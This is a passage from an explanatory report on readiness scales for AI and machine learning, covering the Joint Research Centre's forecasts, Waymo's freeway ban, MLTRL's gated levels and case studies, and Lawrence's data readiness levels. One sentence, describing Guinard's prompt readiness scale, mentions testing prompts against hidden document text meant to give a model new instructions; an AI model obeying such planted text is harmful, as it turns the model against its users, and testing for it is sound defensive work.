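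Showing a language model a few examples is now a standard way to use it. Since late 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have also offered models that look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard, so they can use most office software. However, people usually give these models written instructions, whereas level 3 requires a system that can watch a recording from any domain and repeat the task reliably. Probably no product does this yet. The forecast that level 3 would not soon reach TRL 9 may therefore be correct on a strict reading, even though the reason for it was wrong and the technology is now far above TRL 2.

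The Joint Research Centre was similarly pessimistic about negotiation agents, programs that bargain on someone's behalf. It rated agents that can deal with bluffing, alliances and changing goals at TRL 1 to 3 and expected them to take a long time to reach high levels. In November 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which negotiated in writing with human players of the board game Diplomacy and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Under the Centre's proposal for benchmarks, Cicero might support a rating of TRL 5 or 6, though it does not show that an agent could negotiate a supply contract.

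### Self-driving cars

For self-driving cars, the Joint Research Centre used the six levels of automation from SAE International, an engineering association. At levels 0 to 2 a human drives or supervises constantly, and the Centre rated these levels TRL 9 in both editions. At level 3 the car drives but may prompt the human to take over. At level 4 it needs no human within its *operational design domain*, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. At level 5 it can drive wherever and whenever a typical human driver could.

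In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated level 3 driving automation at TRL 7 on average, with a range from 5 to 9. They rated level 4 at TRL 4 to 7, most commonly 5, and level 5 at TRL 4. The 2020 edition had put level 3 at TRL 8 and level 5 at TRL 1 to 3. The higher rating for level 5 rests largely on simulators and on "shadow mode", in which software runs silently in a car that a human is driving. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledged that level 5 was too poorly defined for a solid estimate. The 2020 edition had listed Waymo's driverless cars in Arizona as a proof of concept for level 5, but the 2022 edition counted them, more sensibly, as level 4.

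The level 4 rating was too low for its date. The report said that no commercial level 4 system existed because no laws permitted one. A few paragraphs later, it described the driverless taxis that Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in late 2020, and called them one of the greatest achievements in autonomous driving so far. The service was small and ran in a very structured setting, but the definition of level 4 allows for that, and the best-performer rule should have put level 4 well above TRL 5.

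Waymo has since expanded, and its cars are now at TRL 9 on city streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than for comparable human drivers.

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying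 to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Although the order applied only to California, Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, its second such halt of the year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

Freeway service had been limited even before the ban. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that Waymo allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. (Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides, so the two may define an area differently.)

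The good safety record is compatible with the ban, because an average over hundreds of millions of miles is weak evidence about safety in a rare situation such as a closed freeway lane. Roadworks are also a likely case of distribution shift, since they change an otherwise familiar road.

The Joint Research Centre's chart could not show any of this. A driverless taxi is at level 4 on both city streets and freeways, so its point would stay at TRL 9 even when the service no longer covered freeways. If the horizontal axis listed conditions instead, with mapped city streets at one level and freeways at the next, the freeway point would have risen when paying passengers began to use the service and fallen in November. Without the regulators' approval that TRL 8 requires, freeway driving in California would now be at TRL 7 at best. The same events show how far away level 5 is, because an ordinary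 driver can usually get past roadworks.

Level 3 driving automation has progressed more slowly. When the Joint Research Centre rated it, the cars on sale could take over only in traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, and the Centre put faster systems at TRL 5 to 7. In 2025 Mercedes-Benz began offering a system in Germany that works at up to 95 km/h on motorways, well below the speed of most traffic there. The Centre also noted that Germany would issue its first permits for level 4 no earlier than 2022. In November 2022 German regulators approved a level 4 driverless parking system that operates in a single car park at Stuttgart airport.

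### The dated forecast for maintenance drones

The forecast with a specific time frame is for drones that inspect and repair structures such as wind turbines and oil platforms. Level 1 drones only inspect the structure, using cameras or other sensors, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated them at TRL 9. Level 2 drones also touch the structure to do a simple job. The researchers found several good prototypes of these, including the Skygauge drone, which tested industrial structures with ultrasound, and an Aerones drone that cleaned, de-iced and coated turbine blades. They rated level 2 at TRL 7 and expected it to reach TRL 9 in three to five years, or between 2025 and 2027 counting from publication.

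For the simplest jobs, level 2 arrived on time by the standard of the Joint Research Centre, which usually treated a product in commercial use as TRL 9. Since 2024 the Swiss company Flyability, which the Centre had cited only for drones that inspect visually, has sold an ultrasonic probe that lets its Elios 3 drone measure the thickness of metal. Another Swiss company, Voliro, offers a drone that presses sensors against tanks and chimneys, and Lucid Bots in the United States sells drones that wash buildings.

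The forecast is less convincing for heavier work. Aerones now services turbine blades mainly with robots that hang from cables. These robots can carry more than a drone and do not depend on a battery to stay in the air, so coating and de-icing may have reached the market without the drone. Level 3, which covers skilled repairs such as sealing cracks, was rated at TRL 2 to 3 because robot arms are heavy and shorten the flight. It still appears to be a research subject.

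This forecast was easier than the others because it started from TRL 7. Working prototypes already existed, so the Joint Research Centre only had to guess how long their makers would need to turn them into products. For translation and learning by demonstration, it had to guess when somebody would find a method.

### Whether the shape of the curve predicted progress

The table shows the levels that were not yet at TRL 9. The column for late 2026 is a rough judgement based on products and services in use, made without a rubric or a panel, so it gives no TRL numbers. The last column shows how Martínez-Plumed and colleagues classified each curve in 2022.

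| Technology and level | TRL in 2020 | TRL in 2022 | Late 2026 | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation 4: high quality, restricted subject | 1–3 | 1–3 | In products | Not classified |
| Translation 5: high quality, any subject | 1 | 1 | In products, uneven quality | Not classified |
| Speech 3: free speech, restricted setting | 3–7 | 3–7 | In products | Not classified |
| Speech 4: native level, any setting | 1–3 | 1–3 | Partly, weak in rarer languages | Not classified |
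| Multi-modal 2: images, sound and video | Not rated | 3–5 | In products, less so in robots | Flat |
| Multi-modal 3: reasoning and common sense | Not rated | 1–3 | In products, clearest in mathematics and programming | Flat |
| Audio-visual 3: any subject | Not rated | 2–6 | In products | Flat |
| Demonstration 3: any domain | 2 | 2 | In products for text, unproven elsewhere | Steep |
| Driving, SAE 4: no driver, set conditions | 5–7 | 4–7 | Daily service in cities, freeways suspended | Flat |
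| Driving, SAE 5: no driver, any conditions | 1–3 | 4 | No service | Flat |
| Maintenance drones 2: simple contact | Not rated | 7 | In products for measuring and washing | Flat |
| Maintenance drones 3: skilled repairs | Not rated | 2–3 | Research | Flat |

Audio-visual generation and multi-modal models fit the Joint Research Centre's view that flat curves are more promising, since both had flat curves and advanced quickly. Learning by demonstration does not fit, because its curve was steep but language models still made rapid progress on it. Translation is on neither list, but its ratings fall from TRL 9 to TRL 1–3 in a single step, and it also advanced quickly. Maintenance drones and driving were both on the flat list, but their broadest levels are still far from the market.

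The evidence for the two successes is also weaker than it looks, because the multi-modal ratings drop from "high" to TRL 3–5 between the first two levels, a drop that another assessor could easily have called steep. With so few cases and such loose definitions, the shape of the curve predicted outcomes no better than guessing.

In hindsight, a better dividing line is between software and machines. Translation, speech, images and reasoning all improved when developers trained larger models on more data, and a company could release the result to millions of people at once. A self-driving taxi or a drone has to work in each physical setting where it operates, and a mistake can injure someone.

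The charts also treat each technology as a separate line, with its own obstacles. Large language models simultaneously raised the lines for translation, reasoning and learning from examples. The Joint Research Centre was probably right that the steep drops needed new techniques, but it wrongly assumed that new techniques come slowly. Its separate charts also could not show that one technique might serve several technologies.

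## Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels

Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) is a development process with ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, for teams that build machine-learning systems. A team applies MLTRL to its own project, whereas the Joint Research Centre rated whole technologies from outside, based on the best example anyone had produced. At each level the team completes certain work, and reviewers then decide whether the project advances, stays at that level or returns to an earlier one.

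*Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020), a short workshop paper from the machine-learning company Augustus Intelligence, set out the first version of the levels and gave one worked example. Alexander Lavin and 14 co-authors from universities, technology companies and NASA's research programmes then expanded the framework in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Communications*. This version added data requirements for every level, made the ethics checks compulsory, and sorted returns to earlier levels into three kinds.

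### Why NASA's process seemed too heavy and software practice too loose

A spaceflight project passes through fixed phases from first concept to end of life, and each phase has its own development cycles and reviews. Lavin and colleagues call this "overkill" for machine learning because most products are not built for space missions. They don't quantify this burden, and they accept that even MLTRL can be too much for a simple project. For basic image classification, they think a model card may be enough. Model cards, proposed by researchers at Google, are short documents that describe what a model does well and badly. Lavin and colleagues think cards alone are not enough for language models in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

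Lavin and colleagues think ordinary software practice has the opposite fault. Software teams iterate quickly, release early and tend to move in a straight line from data to training to testing to launch. In a machine-learning system, a change in one place can alter results elsewhere, and the damage can stay hidden. In an app that chains several models together, the first model can get slightly worse without any visible effect until an unusual image makes the whole app fail. According to Lavin and colleagues, companies usually take a model that somebody else has trained, train it a little more on their own data and launch it, which skips levels 5 to 7. They intend MLTRL to work alongside a team's existing methods, such as agile development.

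### The levels and their reviews

Each level ends with a gated review, in which reviewers decide whether the project has met the criteria for the next level. The team presents the requirements and its results. The reviewers either pass the project or assign specific tasks, quantified where possible. After a pass, the team spends a day or two on what went wrong and which shortcuts it should now clean up. A project may start above level 0 but cannot skip levels after that.

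| Level | Data | Code standard | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 First principles | None, only a plan for getting it | None | Head of the research team |
| 1 Goal-oriented research | Small sample, real or synthetic | Research | Research team |
| 2 Proof of principle | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Research | Not listed |
| 3 System development | As at level 2, plus fixed test sets and mock data | Prototype | Applied-AI specialists and engineers join |
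| 4 Proof of concept | Real data from the intended use | Prototype | Researchers, engineers, subject specialists, product managers |
| 5 Machine-learning capability | As at level 4, prepared for more users | Prototype | Not listed |
| 6 Application development | Altered and hostile examples, data from new sources | Product | Not listed |
| 7 Integrations | A fixed reference set for comparing versions | Product | Not listed |
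| 8 Mission-ready | Live data, with automatic logging | Product | Representatives of all stakeholders |
| 9 Deployment | Live data, monitored | Product | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals |

Where the table has "not listed", each organisation has to choose its own panel. Lavin and colleagues say only that the panel should change as the work changes.

**Level 0** is for work that begins with an idea rather than a task. Researchers read the literature, work out the mathematics and consider what data they would need. To pass, they state their principles, hypotheses and research plan, and the head of the team checks that the mathematics is valid and that the idea might be new or useful. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) compared MLTRL with five other readiness scales and found that none of the others had a level 0. Few companies do research this basic, so most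 projects start at level 3 or 4.

At **level 1**, researchers run small experiments on particular properties of the algorithm rather than trying to raise a benchmark score. The code can be rough, and Lavin and colleagues discourage full testing, but the team must give version numbers to its code, models and data sets from the start. Fellow researchers judge whether the experiments were rigorous, and a project can pass even if its results are disappointing.

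At **Level 2**, the team moves its work to a testbed that imitates the conditions of real use. It writes a formal list of requirements, each with a way to *verify* it (did we build the thing correctly?) and *validate* it (did we build the right thing?). The team passes if it can support its earlier research claims with reproducible analyses. It then decides whether to build a prototype, do more research, or both. Public benchmarks belong at this level, so a high score on MVTec AD would count towards MLTRL 2, whereas on the original scale it would count towards TRL 3 or 4.

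**Level 3** is about the code, which has no level of its own in the original scale. The team rewrites its research code with proper interfaces, documentation and tests, though it expects to discard much of this code later. Reviewers assess how well others could use and extend the software, and whether the team can trace every version of its models and data. They also point out data rules that apply in the field, such as those in health care.

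At **Level 4**, the team first works with real data from the intended use and, in many organisations, with product managers. Besides accuracy, the team reports what the model costs to run and what its users would notice, such as how many false alarms appear among the top results. The reviewers look for evidence that the technology is useful in at least one application, on more than one data set. They also examine data quality, security and privacy. A maker of bracket detectors would discover at this level, if it had not already, how factory photographs differ from those in the benchmark. Projects often pause after passing this level until the organisation has money or people for them.

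### Level 5 and the handover to product development

At level 5, the technology moves from research to product development. The team, which until now has had a model or an algorithm, must have a *capability*, meaning something the technology does as part of a larger process. In Lavin and colleagues' example, a mobile robot that produces depth images with its own sensors is a capability, whereas a method for estimating distance from two camera images is a technique.

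The researchers share what they know through demonstrations, sample programs or an interface that other staff can call, so that the project no longer depends on one specialist. Engineers and product staff join the working group. To pass the gate at the end of this level, the team must have completed every check it wrote down at level 2 and drafted new product requirements that the stakeholders agree on. Lavin and colleagues want this gate to be hard to pass because it commits the organisation to paying for the rest of the project.

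### Levels 6 to 9: from product code to a running system

At **level 6**, software engineers bring the code up to the standard needed for a product that customers will use. They also decide where the model will run, since a model designed for a data centre may be useless on a small computer beside a conveyor belt. The team tests for distribution shift with data from new sources, with changes that should not affect the answer, and with examples designed to fool the model. If users need explanations, the team tests whether they help those users and not just the engineers. The review covers code, product requirements and data pipelines, and the product must comply with the law.

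At **level 7** the team connects the model to the company's existing systems. Lavin and colleagues insist on a mix of infrastructure engineers and machine-learning engineers, because software engineers alone may miss a model's hidden assumptions. The team builds tests for the most critical situations and a "golden dataset" on which it compares each version of the model with the last. It also uses *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. For example, the verdict on a bracket should stay the same if the bracket appears upside down. The tests also look for faulty data at several points in the pipeline, because a model's overall accuracy can hide such faults. The review concentrates on these tests, and in the 2020 version Lavin and Renard required all of them to pass.

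**Level 8** is the last stage before launch. The team gradually tries out the system in its final form, running the model in shadow mode, as makers of self-driving cars do, and in a canary test, which serves a small share of users first. Reviewers check the evidence for every technical and product requirement and decide whether and when to launch.

At **level 9**, the system is in use and the team's work is maintenance. The team monitors the incoming data and the model's outputs for drift. The team has to store the outputs because the correct answers often arrive much later, if at all. The review for this level is repeated on a schedule that suits the product.

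MLTRL levels do not correspond exactly to ordinary TRLs. TRL 7 requires a prototype working in the real environment, whereas a system can pass MLTRL 7 on stored data and not run on live data until the shadow tests at level 8. Anyone who reads "level 7" in a funding proposal therefore needs to know which scale the applicant used.

### Switchbacks

A switchback is a planned or forced return to an earlier level. It differs from simply training a model again on more data, because the component's rating drops and the team has to pass the reviews again on the way back up. Lavin and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

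- A *discovery switchback* follows a technical surprise. A vision algorithm at level 6 may turn out to work only with a better camera than the product will have, and the team then takes it back to level 3 to try it on the cheaper one.
- A *review switchback* is a decision by the reviewers, commonly from level 6 or 7 to level 4. The reason is often a change in priorities or funding.
- An *embedded switchback* is part of the process from the outset. One runs from level 4 to level 2, and another begins at level 9.

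Lavin and colleagues are inconsistent about how far back a deployed system must go when it changes. They write in their description of level 9 that any change to a component must return to level 7 or earlier, but they give level 4 in their description of the switchbacks. The difference is large for a factory that retrains its bracket detector every month. Returning to level 7 would mean repeating the integration and launch tests, which a computer can mostly run by itself. Returning to level 4 would also mean repeating the handover and the application development, which would be impractical to do every month. The level 7 rule is at least workable, and it settles how to treat retraining, which the original scale leaves open.

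Lavin and colleagues warn teams against returning to a level they never completed, since they may lack the skills for it. Most projects start at level 3 or 4, so this warning rules out the switchback from level 4 to level 2 for them.

### The least ready part

The readiness of a whole system equals the lowest level among its parts. If the bracket detector's model is at level 8 and its camera software at level 9, but the pipeline that delivers new photographs is still at level 4, the system is at level 4. The rule stops a team from advertising an impressive model while neglecting the data supply. Other frameworks apply the same rule to separate ratings for data and use.

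Rating a system by its least mature part can still overstate its readiness, because parts that work well alone may fail together, which is why level 7 includes integration tests. It can also understate readiness if it counts parts that the product could do without. The rule makes no exception for these, but one of the teams in the article sent an optional feature back for more work and launched the rest of the system, so it evidently counted only what was in the release.

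### TRL Cards

A TRL Card is a running report on a component, which the team starts after level 0 and updates at each level. Part of it is project information and part is what Lavin and colleagues call implicit knowledge, such as assumptions and odd cases that the developers know about but seldom write down. In the preprint of their article, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) printed a sample card for a tool that helps pathologists to examine brain tissue:

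| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technology name | Neuropathology Copilot v1.0 |
| Level | 4, with a link to earlier cards |
| Research owner and reviewer | A. Lavin, G. Renard |
| Product owner and reviewer | S. Wozniak, S. Jobs |
| Component codes | 1.1, 4.2, 4.3 |
| Summary | Three steps: a model maps the slide, an expert picks points on the map, a second model classifies them |
| Data considerations | An open data set, a pilot set from a laboratory, and simulated sets |
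| Ethics | Anonymous data, no metadata, company checklist |
| Model details | Learns without labels and arranges tissue types in a hierarchy |
| Metrics and results | Over 97% accuracy on the five main brain cancers, about one second per slide |
| Caveats and edge cases | A new imaging source means retraining the whole model |
| Key assumptions | Training and production images come from the same sensors |
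| Intended use | Only with a human expert, not validated for other diseases |

The fields for caveats and assumptions are probably the most useful, because a hospital with a different scanner could see from them that the 97% does not apply to it. The project's online repository, *Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels*, has a longer template with fields for the main requirements and the state of testing. That template ends with a debrief on what the team accomplished, what it postponed, what it learned and which shortcuts it took or removed.

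Behind the card is a list of requirements, and the team gives each one a risk score:

risk = probability of failure × value

The value is a whole number from 1 to 10 that rates how much the component matters. If engineers think there is a 20% chance that new lamps will disrupt the bracket detector, and they give the detector a value of 9, the risk is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. A 50% chance of a fault in the weekly report, with a value of 2, scores 1.0, so the lamp risk takes priority. The formula works less well for rare disasters, because the worst outcome can weigh at most ten times as much as the mildest. A 1% chance of passing a cracked brake bracket scores 0.1 even at the maximum value of 10, the same as a 10% chance of a trivial fault with a value of 1.

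### Ethics and data checks

Every review includes an ethics checklist, which each organisation writes for itself. Lavin and colleagues want it repeated each time because the panel changes and new members may notice new problems. Ethics gets special attention at levels 4, 6 and 7. At level 4 the team knows what the model can do and what data it uses, so it can discuss possible harm in concrete terms. At level 6 the team is working towards a real application, and at level 7 it has tests that could detect unfair results and still has time to act on them.

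The sample checklist in the repository comes from a start-up of about 200 people. Before development, the project's owner answers questions about who owns the data, how people consent to its use and how users could come to harm. After development, there are 15 more questions, each requiring a paragraph-long answer. They include whether the company can shut the software down while it is running, whether error rates differ between groups of users, and whether anybody monitors the model for drift that would make it unfair.

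These are sensible questions, but no particular answer fails the review, so its rigour depends on the organisation conducting it. The repository's sample card for an optimisation algorithm still marks the ethics check as work in progress at level 4. The card that Lavin and Renard printed in 2020, for a system that turns solar panels towards the sun, simply states that the data sets "do not represent any biases".

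A team must plan its data supply at level 0 and show at level 1 that it can collect a representative sample. By level 4 it needs real data of adequate quality, and by level 5 it needs a plan for who controls the data once many engineers use it. At level 8 it must automatically log the distribution of incoming data so that it can notice drift after launch. A team that can't obtain the data it needs should therefore find out before it has built a product around that data.

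### From curved geometry to brain slides and metal parts

Two of the article's five case studies show the process in the most detail, and one of them leads to a product much like the bracket detector. Lavin and a colleague began at level 0 with a theoretical question about how the geometry of a model's internal map affects how it arranges images. At levels 0 and 1, they found that a *hyperbolic* map, in which space grows very fast with distance from the centre, sorts images into a hierarchy without labels. A family tree needs this kind of space because each generation has more members than the last. At level 2, they generated artificial images to isolate particular features. Images that did not belong stood out on the map, so the researchers decided to continue towards an application.

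Between levels 3 and 5, reviewers settled on two uses, examining slides of brain tissue and detecting defects in metal surfaces. They also asked for explanations, a measure of the model's confidence, and a role for a human expert, features that the researchers might otherwise have left until much later. The data checks raised the concern that pathologists might give the tool only the slides they found difficult. If the developers then trained the model on those slides, it would learn from a distorted sample.

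The two uses separated at level 6. Product work on the medical tool continued while part of the project returned to research to improve the data processing with advice from clinicians. A pharmaceutical company then took over the tool and integrated it into its own software. The metal-inspection product went on to level 9, where the team discovered that its balance between false alarms and missed defects varied by site. The team used the switchback from level 9 to level 4 and added a check for this variation to its automatic tests.

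The tests at levels 6 and 8 should reveal distribution shift, but in this case the gates before launch missed it and the evidence came from the field. The process did give the team an orderly way to respond. Lavin and colleagues give no error rates from before or after the change, so a reader cannot tell how serious the problem was.

### Running a particle-physics simulator in reverse

The other account concerns Etalumis, a project to work backwards from the results of particle collisions to their causes. Physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, use a simulator called SHERPA. It makes a long series of random choices about what happens in a collision and produces the result that a detector would record. Etalumis has to start from a recorded result and infer which choices probably led to it. By Bayes' rule,

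p(choices | result) ∝ p(result | choices) × p(choices)

A set of choices is a likely explanation if it was probable to begin with and would often produce this result. The difficulty is that there are enormously many possible sets.

CERN scientists took part in the reviews at levels 1 and 2, and the team noted early that its method would have to work with the SHERPA simulator. By level 3, making the two work together had become the central problem. SHERPA has a million lines of code from two decades of work, so rewriting it was not possible. Instead, the team built a connection that intercepts each of SHERPA's requests for a random number and lets the inference program supply the number. The program can then steer the simulation and record every choice without changing SHERPA. At level 3 the team also realised that it would need a supercomputer, and wrote its prototype accordingly.

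At level 4 the inference was too slow, so that component returned to level 2 through the embedded switchback. The researchers developed a version in which a neural network goes through one very computationally intensive round of training and then gives quick answers for each new result. Work on the rest of the system continued meanwhile. Engineers at a US supercomputing centre helped enlarge the tests step by step, until the project had carried out the largest calculation of its kind.

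Lavin and colleagues' claim that without MLTRL the link to SHERPA might have become an impossible obstacle later seems overstated. The project aimed to run existing simulators in reverse, and a competent team would have asked early how to connect to one. The return from level 4 to level 2 is better evidence of MLTRL's value, since a team on a fixed schedule might well have kept the slow method. The switchback suited this project, though researchers also go back and improve slow methods without any framework.

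A shorter account, of a NASA project that uses cameras to find meteors, has the clearest example of a component being held back from a release. At level 8, the team was trying a technique that lets a model learn from unlabelled images. It helped slightly but needed more work, so the team sent it back to level 7 and released everything else. After the release, monitoring at level 9 showed that the system had mistaken fireflies and other insects in Australia and New Zealand for meteors.

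The account of a medical diagnosis program does not describe any return to an earlier level. The program estimates whether a patient's symptoms would disappear if a given disease were cured. To leave level 0, its developers needed agreement among doctors on which diseases cause which symptoms, and a mathematical proof that the question could be answered from data. At level 2, they had to test how much the program's answers depended on assumptions that cannot be checked directly. These requirements are specific to programs that reason about causes, and they show how much each team has to add to the general criteria.

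### Is the process "proven"?

Lavin and Renard called their process "proven" in 2020 on the basis of one example. The 2022 article repeats the word and adds "industry-hardened". It relies on the five accounts, which Lavin and colleagues say were supplied by co-authors, and they state that the study generated no data. None of the accounts compares a project with a similar one that did not use MLTRL, and none describes a failed project or a team that abandoned the process. Lavin and colleagues suggest that organisations measure how long their projects spend at each level. Such figures would be valuable, but the article reports none. Even the original TRLs have better support, from the study of 62 US defence programmes.

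The dates also make it unclear whether these projects used the framework. The Etalumis team published its main results in 2019, and the meteor project began to use machine learning in 2017, but the framework first appeared in print in June 2020. Lavin may have used it privately before then, or somebody could equally have sorted the history of a successful project into levels afterwards.

The sample cards illustrate the format and do not document real reviews, since at least some of their entries must be placeholders. The card for brain tissue lists S. Wozniak and S. Jobs, the names of two Apple founders, as the product's owner and reviewer. The 2020 card for solar panels has the same two names and the same component codes.

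Many of MLTRL's individual checks, such as shadow tests and monitoring for drift, were already good practice, and they address real failures. But evidence is missing on whether the full set of ten levels and ten reviews produces better systems than a few good tests would, and on how much time and money it takes.

Outside groups have so far mostly borrowed just the levels. Mayo Clinic Laboratories uses them in a teaching exercise, and *RAIL* (2026) merges them with two other scales. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review, rates published studies using a machine-learning version of TRLs whose wording resembles MLTRL in places. Two raters judged each study only by what it reported and chose the lower level when in doubt. This is a reasonable way to sort papers, but it doesn't include MLTRL's gated reviews, cards or switchbacks. No outside team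 appears to have published a trial of the full process.

### Products built on another company's language model

Lavin and colleagues finished their article shortly before ChatGPT appeared and expected teams to have fairly full control of their models. Many teams now build on a large language model owned by a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic and reach it over the internet. They write instructions for the model and connect it to their own documents and software, but never see its training data.

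MLTRL allows for ready-made models. A team using one to recognise objects can start at level 3, or level 4 in the 2020 version, provided it tests the model thoroughly on its own data. Most of the later levels also apply to these models. A team can build a golden dataset of customer questions, run the product in shadow mode and monitor the answers, all without knowing how the model works inside.

The framework is harder to apply where it assumes that the team controls the model. The team can fill in the card's entry on training data only by copying what the supplier has published. It also cannot take the model back to level 2, so if the model is at fault, the team can only change the model's instructions, add safeguards or switch suppliers. The minimum rule needs a level for every part, but the supplier may not provide the evidence needed to assign one to the model. If the supplier changes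 the model, the product has a new component and should go back to level 7, even though the team has changed nothing and may not have noticed.

No published study seems to have applied MLTRL itself to such a product. The nearest work is *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026), which adapts TRLs to prompts, the instructions a company gives a language model. Guinard does not cite MLTRL, but his nine levels also have gates. A prompt must work on a representative sample at level 3 and on a set of questions with known answers at level 4. Level 6 covers messy input and the effect of using a different model, and level 7 covers attacks, such as hidden text in a document meant to give the model new instructions. At level 9, the prompt is in full use and constantly monitored.

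Guinard also scores each prompt from 0 to 100 on reliability, robustness, compliance and safety, documentation, and cost. A prompt reaches a level only if its weighted total and all five separate scores meet that level's minimums. In his example, a prompt scores 78, 83, 62, 70 and 55, in that order, with a total of 68. It passes level 4, which requires a total of at least 65 and separate scores of at least 60, 60, 60, 50 and 40. If its compliance and safety score dropped to 59, it would fail. The thresholds are illustrative, and Guinard reports no trial on real prompts.

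In this scheme, the prompt, the model it runs on and the model's settings form one package with one version number. Changing the model therefore creates a new package, which is close to the MLTRL rule about changed components. But Guinard lists how to deal with evolving models among the questions he has not solved.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) deals with agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves. It does not define a series of levels. Technical tests come first, and the organisation then adds evidence that the agent complies with the law and that somebody is responsible for approving, monitoring and auditing it. The test results and this evidence inform a single decision about release, much like the review at MLTRL 8.

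A company that builds on someone else's model can reduce silent changes if the supplier lets it stay on a fixed version. It could then treat each move to a newer version as a switchback to level 7 and test that version on its golden dataset before customers use it. But when the supplier withdraws the old version, the company must move by the supplier's deadline, even if the new model has not passed.

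## Scales that rate data and use case separately from the algorithm

MLTRL sets data requirements at every level but gives each component a single rating for its model, code and data together. Three other proposals divide this rating. In 2017, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence proposed a separate scale for data. In 2019, a software company in Vienna rated the task, the algorithm and the data on six separate scales and took the lowest rating as the result. In 2026, engineers at the University of Stuttgart published a scale that requires a project to define its problem and check its data before the technical work begins.

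### Data Readiness Levels

Lawrence, then at Amazon and the University of Sheffield, thought academic machine learning concentrated too much on models. Researchers usually work with benchmark data that others have prepared, so the model is the only part they can improve. In most other projects, someone must first find, clean and understand the data, but plans rarely allow enough time or money for this.

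Lawrence took from TRLs the idea that a label can make people think about something vague. Psychologists distinguish vivid information from pallid information, which people tend to neglect, and Lawrence considered "data" as pallid a word as "technology". A TRL at least makes managers consider how much development a technology still needs. With a similar label for data, they could ask what level a data set will have reached by the time the statisticians start work. His scale replaces the nine steps of TRLs with three bands, C, B and A, whose numbered sub-levels run from C4, the worst, to A1, the best. It does not use the TRL test environments.

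Band C concerns access to the data. At C4, somebody believes the data exists but nobody has checked, which Lawrence calls "hearsay data". In the bracket factory, this might be a remark that the old inspection station must have saved its pictures somewhere. The data reaches C1 when an analyst can load it into software and the legal, ethical and privacy questions are settled. To get there, the factory might have to find the pictures on four different machines, convert an obsolete file format, and get permission to use the pictures that show workers.

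Band B concerns faithfulness, or whether the data set contains what people say it contains. The analyst looks for missing values, wrong units, sensor noise and damage from spreadsheets, which sometimes turn gene names into dates. The analyst also checks how people collected the data. In the bracket example, inspectors might have passed many damaged parts as good, or the night shift might have saved no pictures. Data at B1 can still have such faults, but the analyst knows about them.

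Band A concerns whether the data suits a particular question, so a data set cannot be rated A until somebody has defined a task. The bracket pictures might be A1 for recognising damaged parts but only B1 for identifying which press damages them, because nobody recorded which press made each bracket. Reaching A1 often requires more labelling by experts or collecting new data.

Later work on scientific data has kept parts of this scheme. *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (2026) treats a data set as completely ready only for a concrete use, as Lawrence does. *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale* (2025) rates data by how much technical preparation it has had, on five levels (raw, cleaned, labelled, feature-engineered and fully AI-ready). These levels are easier to check than Lawrence's bands, but somebody still has to judge whether the prepared data can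 answer a new question. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) uses data readiness as a criterion for military AI.

### A malaria study with a fault in Band B

Lawrence's best example is a project with Makerere University in Uganda that examined whether malaria cases in different districts were correlated, and how they related to rainfall, altitude and vegetation. Collecting and aligning the data took 70% to 80% of the work. Some districts had split in two during the period, so the team also had to divide those districts' earlier records.

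For privacy reasons, the university received only regional totals of malaria cases. A doctoral student, Ricardo Andrade-Pacheco, found no correlation between districts and had to report a negative result in his thesis. He and a colleague later worked at UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data laboratory that had permission to see the figures from individual health centres. There they found that the totals included centres with missing values. When they changed the model to allow for the gaps, the expected correlation appeared, which showed that a fault in Band B had produced a false negative in Band A.

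Lawrence thinks the team would have questioned the totals earlier if it had known about data readiness levels. This is plausible, but he also writes that the people who supplied the totals may not have known how the gaps had been handled, and that nothing could replace looking at the raw data. Knowing the levels would not have given the team access to the raw data, but the team could have recognized that its data had not reached B1 and that a negative result was therefore weak evidence.

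In his other, more modest example, he wanted to turn the web pages of a conference series, with 3,198 papers, into a data set that he could load with one command. The material was all electronic and raised no privacy or copyright issues, so he planned to do it in a few spare hours at the weekend. It took about six working days, largely because accented names, joined letters and typesetting commands kept breaking the files.

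Lawrence describes this as a move from C4 to C1, but C4 is for hearsay data, and the papers were on a public website. The starting point was probably C3 or C2, but he describes only C4, C1, B1 and A1, so two analysts might agree on the band and still disagree on the number. Lawrence offered the scheme as a draft for discussion, and he acknowledges that two anecdotes can't show how useful it would be.

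### The six dimensions of the READINESSnavigator

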